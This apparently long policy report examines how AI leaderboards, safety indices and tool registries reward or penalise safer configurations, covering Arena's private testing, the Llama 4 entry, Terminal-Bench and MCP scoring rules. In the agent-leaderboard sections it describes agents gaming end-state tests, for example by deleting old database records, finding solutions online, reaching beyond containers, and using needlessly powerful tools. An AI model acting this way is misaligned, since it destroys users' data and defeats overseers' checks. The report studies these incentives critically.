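Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous names. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta and ten from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. A company could test many versions and publish only the best score.

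Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score raises that score partly through luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

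Singh and colleagues also simulated versions that differed in quality. They reported gains of about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 from testing 20, which are hard to reconcile. LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gain depended on how much variation the researchers chose to simulate. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. This is plausible for the part of the gain due to luck, because tripling the number of votes cuts random error by about 40%.

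New votes don't remove the gain from choosing a version that people really prefer. LMArena sees this as a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. That is reasonable if voters' preferences are a good guide to which version is best, but they may not be a good guide when it comes to refusals.

If a company tested two equally capable versions of a model, one that refused 3% of prompts on ethical grounds and another that refused 10%, the first would rate about 17 points higher by the estimates above. With the same margins of error, it would score higher nearly nine times in ten. The company could then release the less cautious version without anyone having decided to weaken its safeguards. Whether that is a loss depends on which prompts the more cautious version refused. There is no evidence that Meta's versions differed in this way.

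Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena prompts. In their experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result does not show an equal gain on Arena itself. The experiment is still good evidence that a company can tune a model to the kinds of prompts Arena's visitors write.

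Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They became suspicious when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than its rivals. LMArena also disputes that it favours large companies. It says that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models.

### The Llama 4 version on the leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 on the leaderboard, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* includes a correction noting that this version was not the one people could download.

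LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, which The Decoder (2025) reported showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version ranked far lower when LMArena added it, in 32nd place according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

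Meta said it was experimenting with different versions. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry experimental. The score may have accurately measured how much voters liked the experimental model, but it provided little information about the one people could download.

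Arena has since changed its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, a company that wants an early public score must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If it releases a different one, Arena removes the entry until it can retest the model. Scores from private tests count as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version.

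Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations, and the April rules clearly adopt only one of them.

| Recommendation | Rule in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Companies receive the results of private tests confidentially |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Companies may test several, as far as Arena's capacity allows |
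| Retire proprietary and open models in equal proportions | No quota |
| Show models more often when their ratings are uncertain | Usually equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

The new rules would probably stop a repeat of the Llama 4 case, but a company can still test many versions and release whichever one voters like best.

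### What agent leaderboards record

Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer. Harbor is the software that runs the benchmark, and its *Core Concepts* documentation defines each task as an instruction, a container and a test script. The container keeps the agent away from files on the tester's machine. Terminal-Bench recommends running recent versions in a cloud sandbox because some tasks need specialised chips.

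The agents have to work without approval prompts because nobody is there to answer them. An agent that stopped to ask before deleting a file would wait until its time ran out. The published command for a run specifies the benchmark, the agent, the model and the number of attempts, but not permissions.

Terminal-Bench's leaderboards for versions 2.1 and 4.0 have no column for permissions or isolation. The 2.1 table lists the agent, the model, the organisations behind them, the date and the accuracy. The 4.0 table includes cost and the amount of text processed. Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard* requires at least five attempts per task and forbids custom time limits or extra computing resources, but the form that describes an entry has no field for permission settings.

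According to Snorkel AI's description of version 2.0, the tests check only the final state of the container, not the agent's commands or intermediate steps. An agent asked to speed up a report from a sales database could rewrite a slow query, or it could delete ten years of old records so that there is less to search. If the test measured only the report's speed, either approach would pass.

Terminal-Bench checks successful runs for cheating. It reports that some agents had found solutions on the internet, so it planned to have another agent review every passing run. That protects the accuracy of the score, but an agent can solve a task honestly and still act recklessly. The cheating also shows that the containers don't fully isolate the agents, because an agent with internet access can affect systems outside its container.

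The agent program can matter as much as the model. On version 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own agent. Claude 5 Fable scored 83.1% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The margins of error were about two points, so first and second place are effectively tied. Someone choosing between them would learn more from how each agent handles permissions than from the 0.3-point difference.

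Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, goes further and lists each model version only with the agent that gave it the best result. That setup may be one that nobody would want to use at work.

### What happens if users copy the settings

Running agents unattended is a sensible way to measure them. Terminal-Bench (2026) listed 75 tasks for version 3.0, so five attempts at each would take 375 runs. If people had to approve actions, the results would depend partly on how quickly and how well they answered. Most mistakes are also harmless because the tester can throw the container away afterwards.

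A user who turns off approval prompts to match a benchmark setup, but doesn't also run the agent in a container, loses the container's protection. A command that frees disk space by deleting a folder does no harm in a test container, but on a laptop it could destroy the only copy of someone's work.

The setting is easy to copy. Anthropic documents Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option alongside safer ways to choose a permission mode. Nous Research's *Claude Code*, a guide for another agent that operates Claude Code, recommends a mode without permission confirmations as "ideal for automation". The guide's reason is convenience, and it doesn't mention leaderboards. It shows that advice to run without prompts reaches users, but whether they learn it from benchmarks is unknown. Researchers could search public project files for benchmark commands and check whether people run them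 inside a container.

Benchmarks could also affect how companies train their models. A model that stops to ask before a destructive action would fail unattended tasks that a less cautious model completes, though the published scores don't show how often this happens. A company can turn off an agent's confirmation prompts for the test and leave them on in the product, but a model's own tendency to ask is harder to turn on and off.

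### Counting only safe successes

A leaderboard could count a task as solved only if the agent also stayed within suitable limits. The privilege tests by Parkinson and colleagues show how much this could change the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 19.9% of the tasks. Qwen3.5-397B completed 18.8% without a needlessly powerful tool and used one in another 77.2%. If all the runs with such a tool succeeded, Qwen's total success rate was 96%.

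Qwen could lead by as much as 76 percentage points in a ranking by completed tasks. If only successes without a powerful tool counted, Claude's score would be between 12.0% and 19.9%, depending on how many of its successes involved one. Qwen would then lead by at most 7 points and might fall slightly behind.

The gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary workplace, where narrower tools don't always fail on the first call. Even so, a company that saw only the completion rates could pick the model that behaves more dangerously and think it was simply more capable.

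### Grades for AI companies

Company indices cover what developers disclose and promise as well as how their models perform. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Ten indicators concern information sharing. Seven experts assigned the grades using public documents, test results and a voluntary survey, and each chose how to weight the indicators.

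| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F |

The last column covers plans for preventing extreme harm from advanced AI. The top three companies each got its best grade for information sharing and its worst for existential safety. A company can evidently be fairly open about its work without having a convincing plan for the largest risks.

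The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only what companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their sources of training data or the energy used in training. A company gets a point for disclosing enough about its energy use, however much it uses. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

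Part of the fall may come from stricter rules. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the researchers changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, and those that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. A low score can therefore mean that a company keeps secrets or that it put little work into the index.

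The 2024 edition is good evidence that companies respond to this kind of scoring. The researchers asked companies for reports for the first time that year, and each company that had also taken part in 2023 published new information, on nearly 17 indicators on average. But AI21 Labs, which disclosed its training energy and emissions in 2024, stopped doing so in 2025. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one.

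### Whether disclosure reflects practice

Eight companies appear in both indices, in a similar order, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. The two indices would agree to some extent even if disclosure were unrelated to practice, because the Safety Index also gives credit for disclosure and its reviewers cannot reward precautions they don't know about. The correlation therefore does not by itself show that more open companies are safer.

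The Safety Index's own reviewers called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". They concluded that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that differed from their commercial conduct and positions on legislation. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that voluntary commitments were eroding before governments had replaced them.

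Those four companies also have the four highest grades. The overlap makes some sense, because a company must make a pledge before it can weaken one. Still, a user can't treat a high grade as a promise that the company will keep its safeguards.

These are expert judgements, and the institute that publishes them also campaigns for AI regulation. To test whether disclosure reflects practice, outsiders would have to compare a company's documents with what its staff do. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could in principle do this. Public documents may also become a less complete guide. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found that companies increasingly share information privately, so a company could tell regulators more while its public score falls.

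### Which effects appear on leaderboards

Arena's votes are the clearest case of a penalty, because voters usually prefer an answer to a justified refusal. Selective testing and the Llama 4 entry are closer to manipulation, although a private test can also help a company find a better model. Agent leaderboards mainly show neglect, since a careful run and a reckless one earn the same point if they end in the same state. They may also penalise models that stop to ask.

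The Transparency Index is designed not to measure companies' conduct, and the Safety Index can miss it when reviewers have only a company's own account. Neither shows the kind of adverse selection Edelman found among privacy seals. In the Transparency Index, companies that volunteered a report were on average more open than the others, perhaps because the researchers also scored companies that did not submit one.

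## Scoring rules that favour safer configurations

The best evidence that a metric can make software safer comes from Google Play. In August 2017, Google began warning developers whose apps requested permissions that similar apps did not need.

### Google Play's permission warnings

*Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. A model turns each app into a vector, using its name, category and description, as well as data on which apps users click on together. The 150 to 200 apps with the closest vectors become the app's peers. At first, Google warned a developer if fewer than 1% of the peers requested a given permission. In September 2018 it raised the threshold to 3%, so for an app with 200 peers, it warned the developer if five or fewer of them requested the permission.

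Only the developer sees the warning, in a report on the app's test results. Google names the unusual permission and adds that unnecessary requests "can affect your app's visibility on Google Play", but the developer may keep the permission.

By February 2019 Google had issued warnings about 19,215 apps, and 59% of them had dropped at least one permission. Peddinti and colleagues compared these apps with two groups that received no warning.

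| Group | Apps | Dropped at least one permission | Permissions dropped per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 19,215 | 59% | 2.7 |
| Unusual requests, no warning | About 12,000 | 45% | 1.7 |
| No unusual requests | Over 1 million | 9% | 0.3 |

The fairest comparison is with unwarned apps that made similar requests, which gives an effect of about 14 percentage points. This may still be too high, because Google did not choose at random which developers to warn. The unwarned developers did not receive the test report, and developers who use the report may be more careful in general.

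Developers removed only 5,725 (20%) of the 28,446 permissions that Google had flagged. They removed 65% of flagged requests for the phone's list of accounts, but only 7% of those for the camera. Even if each of the 5,725 removals came from a different app, nearly half of the apps that removed any permissions removed only ones the warning had not mentioned. Peddinti and colleagues suggest that the warning led developers to review all their requests, but some may have been revising their apps anyway.

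The study was large, had a comparison group and measured a real security setting, so it is good evidence that comparing developers with their peers can reduce excessive access. It does not show that a public score would work as well.

### Comparing agent tools with their peers

A registry could send similar warnings to developers of agent tools. If the sales-database tool requested permission to delete records and almost no similar tool did, the registry would warn the tool's developer.

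This would be harder than on Android, where an app has to declare its permissions. A local MCP server can use the client's privileges without declaring them, so the registry would have to run the server and watch what it does. Remote servers that request named scopes are easier to compare. There are also far fewer tools than apps: Google Play had more than 2 million apps, while a group of 200 peers would be nearly 1% of all known MCP servers. Many tools have only a handful of close rivals.

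The method also fails when excessive access is normal. A permission that 3% or more of the peers request triggers no warning, even if none of them needs it.

Developers could evade the comparison by publishing lookalikes. With 200 peers and a 3% threshold, six copies that request the same permission would be enough to prevent a warning. Peddinti and colleagues think app developers have little reason to try this, because the warning is private and developers don't know how many copies they would need, but a public score would give them a reason. A developer could also describe a sales tool as "database administration" so that the registry compares it with more powerful tools. A registry should therefore probably start with private warnings, which Google (2020) was still using two and a half years after the launch.

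### Showing what nobody has tested

OpenSSF's Scorecard prints a question mark beside an inconclusive check and leaves that check out of the average. This can make an untested tool look excellent. Suppose a registry bases 40% of a tool's score on its description, 30% on maintenance and 30% on security. The sales-database tool has full marks for description and maintenance, but the registry's scanner could not test its security. If the registry leaves security out of the average, the tool scores 100. With security included, its score could be anything from 70 to 100, so the registry should show that range and the words "security not tested".

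Ranges are awkward to sort. If the registry sorts by the middle of the range, which is 85, any developer who expects less than 50 for security would rank higher by blocking the scanner. Sorting by the bottom of the range removes that incentive, but it penalises servers whose login keeps the scanner out, so the registry would need a way to sign in to them.

Publishing a bad result can also help attackers. OpenSSF doesn't check whether a project's maintainers use two-factor authentication, because GitHub keeps that information private. OpenSSF suggests it should perhaps stay private, since accounts without this protection are so vulnerable. A public "no login" mark on a server that holds private data would similarly show attackers which server to target, so a registry should give the developer some time to fix the problem before publishing the mark.

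### Making a weak security score count for more

A weighted average lets a good description make up for poor security. A weighted geometric mean makes this much harder because it multiplies the scores instead of adding them. If D, M and S are the scores for description, maintenance and security, the two rules are:

- weighted average = 0.4D + 0.3M + 0.3S
- weighted geometric mean = D^0.4 × M^0.3 × S^0.3

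The table shows the totals for a tool with full marks for description and maintenance.

| Security | Weighted average | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 1 | 70 | 25 |
| 20 | 76 | 62 |
| 50 | 85 | 81 |
| 80 | 94 | 94 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Under the average, an extra point for security always adds 0.3 to the total. Under the geometric mean, it adds about 0.9 when the security score is 20 and 0.35 when it is 80, so developers gain most by fixing a serious weakness. The choice of rule can also change how tools rank. A tool that scores 75 on everything gets a total of 75 under both rules. It narrowly loses under the average to a tool with 20 for security and perfect marks elsewhere, but beats that tool by 13 points under the geometric mean.

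The geometric mean lowers a tool's total too much when a low score is wrong or irrelevant. A public weather tool could get 0 for security because it has no login, and its total would be 0 even though it is safe. A false alarm that cuts a tool's security score from 100 to 20 lowers its total by 38 points, instead of 24 with an arithmetic mean. If a tool scores 0 for both maintenance and security, its developer would gain nothing by fixing only one of them.

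The geometric mean also rewards minimal security fixes, since raising the security score from 0 to 1 raises the total from 0 to 25. Counting security scores below 5 as 5 would remove that jump, but then a tool with no security could get 41. A registry should use the geometric mean only if its security tests are accurate. With a scanner like Kraishan's, whose warnings about broad permissions were wrong about three-quarters of the time, the geometric mean would mostly magnify the scanner's mistakes.

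### Requiring a login for a high grade

Some protections work better as requirements than as ways to earn points. A registry could give no grade above C to any remote tool that can change data and doesn't require callers to log in. Its developer could not then make up for the missing login with better descriptions or more stars.

This rule would miss a read-only tool that shows the company's sales records to anyone. Anthropic's listing rule is closer to what users need. It requires OAuth if a connector's tools act on a user's account, and allows connectors for public data to have no login. A registry that required a login for all private data would flag the sales tool but not the weather tool. It would have to exempt local stdio servers, which have no login to test.

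Developers could get around the rule by hiding a write function inside a general-purpose tool. Anthropic rejects any tool that combines reading and writing, even if its description explains both. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* likewise require a separate tool for each operation. A server could also accept any key, so the tester should try an invented key as well as no key. A token can grant too much access even when the login is genuine, so its permissions need a separate test.

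### Testing what a tool does

A tester can check a read-only label by signing in to a demo account, recording its contents, calling the tool and looking for changes. A tool labelled read-only fails this check if it deletes a record. But each service needs its own demo account, and a few calls can't cover every input.

Some directories already do part of this. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* list mismatches between a tool's labels and its behaviour as a common reason for rejection. In *Upload and submit your plugin*, OpenAI asks developers for five test cases that should work and three in which the plugin should not act, such as when a user asks a plugin that can only search and read notes to delete them all. To certify an MCP server, Microsoft tests each tool with credentials from the publisher, and tries adversarial scenarios if the server acts on user data.

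With test credentials, which Glama also uses, a server doesn't lose points for requiring a login. But they create another account that someone could steal, and OpenAI requires that account to work without a second sign-in step. The account should therefore hold only invented data. A dishonest developer could also make the tool behave well only for the test account. Unannounced repeat tests from ordinary accounts, like the repeat measurements in the Gujarat trial, would make this harder.

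### Checking again after a change

OpenAI scans the servers of published plugins every day. If a developer changes a tool's definition, the old one stays in use until the new one passes automated checks. New tools stay unavailable until they pass, and an unfinished check doesn't count as a pass.

However, OpenAI stores only the definition and not the server's code, so a change to the code takes effect at once. The developer of the sales-database tool could replace a narrow token with a broad one without changing the definition. Glama can catch more changes in open-source servers because it reruns its tests after every new commit (a saved change to the code). For remote servers, it compares tool definitions between visits and logs the traffic from its own test sessions.

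Repeated checks also slow developers down. According to a Microsoft notice reproduced in Tophhie Cloud Blog's *Introducing dynamic tool discovery for MCP-based agents and connectors* (2026), developers previously had to repackage, revalidate and republish an agent or connector whenever a tool it used changed. Microsoft then introduced updates without republishing, with the rollout due to finish by July 2026. This saves work, but some changes probably reach users with fewer checks.

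### What official directories require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each run a directory for their own AI products and list only servers that meet their conditions. The Microsoft column covers Microsoft's gallery of partner connectors for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is separate from its certification program.

| | Anthropic connectors | OpenAI plugins with MCP servers | Microsoft 365 Copilot partner connectors |
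|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | Anyone on a paid Claude plan, with some limits for organisations | People and businesses with a verified identity | Firms with a Microsoft business contact and a signed agreement |
| Login | OAuth for user accounts, none for public data | OAuth, none, or a mixture | OAuth where users sign in |
| Labels | Read-only or destructive, as applicable | Explicit values for read-only, destructive and open-world | Read-only on every tool |
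| Review | Automated scan, with tests of each tool for some connectors | Automated checks and a review team with a demo account | Review with a test account |

Microsoft's gallery has the strictest permissions rule, because it enables only tools that search and fetch. OpenAI requires permission requests to be no broader than the plugin needs. Anthropic forbids connectors in fields such as finance and medicine from enabling irreversible actions without the user's explicit confirmation.

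These requirements do block some submissions. In an April 2026 copy of its help page, Anthropic listed missing annotations first among the reasons for delay or rejection and attributed 30% of rejections to them. But that figure covers only missing annotations and doesn't measure whether the ones developers later added were true.

Anthropic lists most connectors under the label "Community" after an automated scan. Connectors that seem especially useful may get a closer review and the label "Verified". Anthropic warns that this review "isn't a security audit" and that developers can change their tools afterwards. Anthropic lets developers list a connector with safe defaults and give business customers a separate address with greater permissions. Those customers may then use a configuration that nobody at Anthropic has reviewed.

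OpenAI's submission form can't connect to a server that uses API keys, so a developer with such a server has to add OAuth, ask OpenAI for help or drop the key. OpenAI tells developers not to declare a protected server as open, but dropping the key would be the least work, so the form could encourage developers to leave their servers unprotected.

### Whether to rank at all

The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry deliberately doesn't rank servers, so nobody can improve their ranking there by removing a login. Other directories could do the same. They could instead list facts, such as whether a tool can write and when someone last tested it, and let users filter by them. OpenSSF recommends something similar to users who need particular protections. Some users want such choices. In early 2026 the MCP maintainers reported that about 17% of users had turned on GitHub's read-only mode,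 although no MCP client let people filter tools by their labels.

Aggregators will rank tools anyway, and every list has some order. Alphabetical order rewards a name like "AAA Database", and putting the newest first rewards needless updates. The AI companies' own directories also favour some tools over others. Anthropic promises not to recommend one connector over another, but describes its directory's ranking as usage-based. OpenAI shows only selected plugins on its directory's main pages, and looks for usefulness and user satisfaction when choosing them. If careful directories stopped ranking, users would probably rely more on rankings that ignore security. A better compromise is to require basic protections and then sort the remaining tools by how well they fit the user's search.

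If a directory ranks servers by usage, the way it counts users can affect whether requiring a login lowers a server's rank. Anthropic counts the accounts that sent a server any message in the past 30 days, including those that never finished signing in. A login that deters half of a server's visitors therefore doesn't immediately lower its rank, though it would if Anthropic counted only completed tool calls. But the health badge in the developer's private dashboard counts calls rejected for authentication problems as errors, which gives a developer who wants a clean badge a small reason to reject fewer callers.

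### Small developers, false alarms and disclosed flaws

Strict rules can favour large firms. Microsoft's certification program does not accept direct submissions from independent publishers who don't own the underlying service, and its partner gallery requires a signed agreement. In *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer reported a fourth rejection after waiting one to two weeks each time. A large company can assign someone to handle repeated submissions that a lone developer may abandon.

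Some strict rules are inexpensive to meet. Anthropic charges no listing fee and requires no negotiated contract. An automated test that calls a server without a key costs the developer far less than a SOC 2 report. Small developers also responded to Google's warnings. About a third of the warned apps that dropped a permission had fewer than 10,000 installs.

False alarms are a bigger problem, because they penalise careful developers and lead everyone to ignore warnings. Google limited the damage by warning only about very unusual requests and letting developers keep those requests. Registries could likewise send doubtful findings privately and deduct points only for problems that their scanners identify reliably, such as unpinned packages. Developers also need a way to appeal without major drawbacks. OpenAI allows appeals against automated findings but pauses automatic tool updates until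 it decides the appeal, so a developer with an urgent fix might have to withdraw it.

A registry can limit deductions to unfixed flaws, as OpenSSF does, because deducting points for every disclosed flaw would reward developers for hiding them. A developer who fixes a flaw before announcing it loses no points. A registry could also wait 90 days after a disclosure before deducting points, which would protect developers who respond promptly to an outsider's report. Some developers would still fix flaws without telling anyone, leaving users of older versions unaware that they need to update. Awarding points for security notices might help, although developers could earn them by publishing trivial notices.
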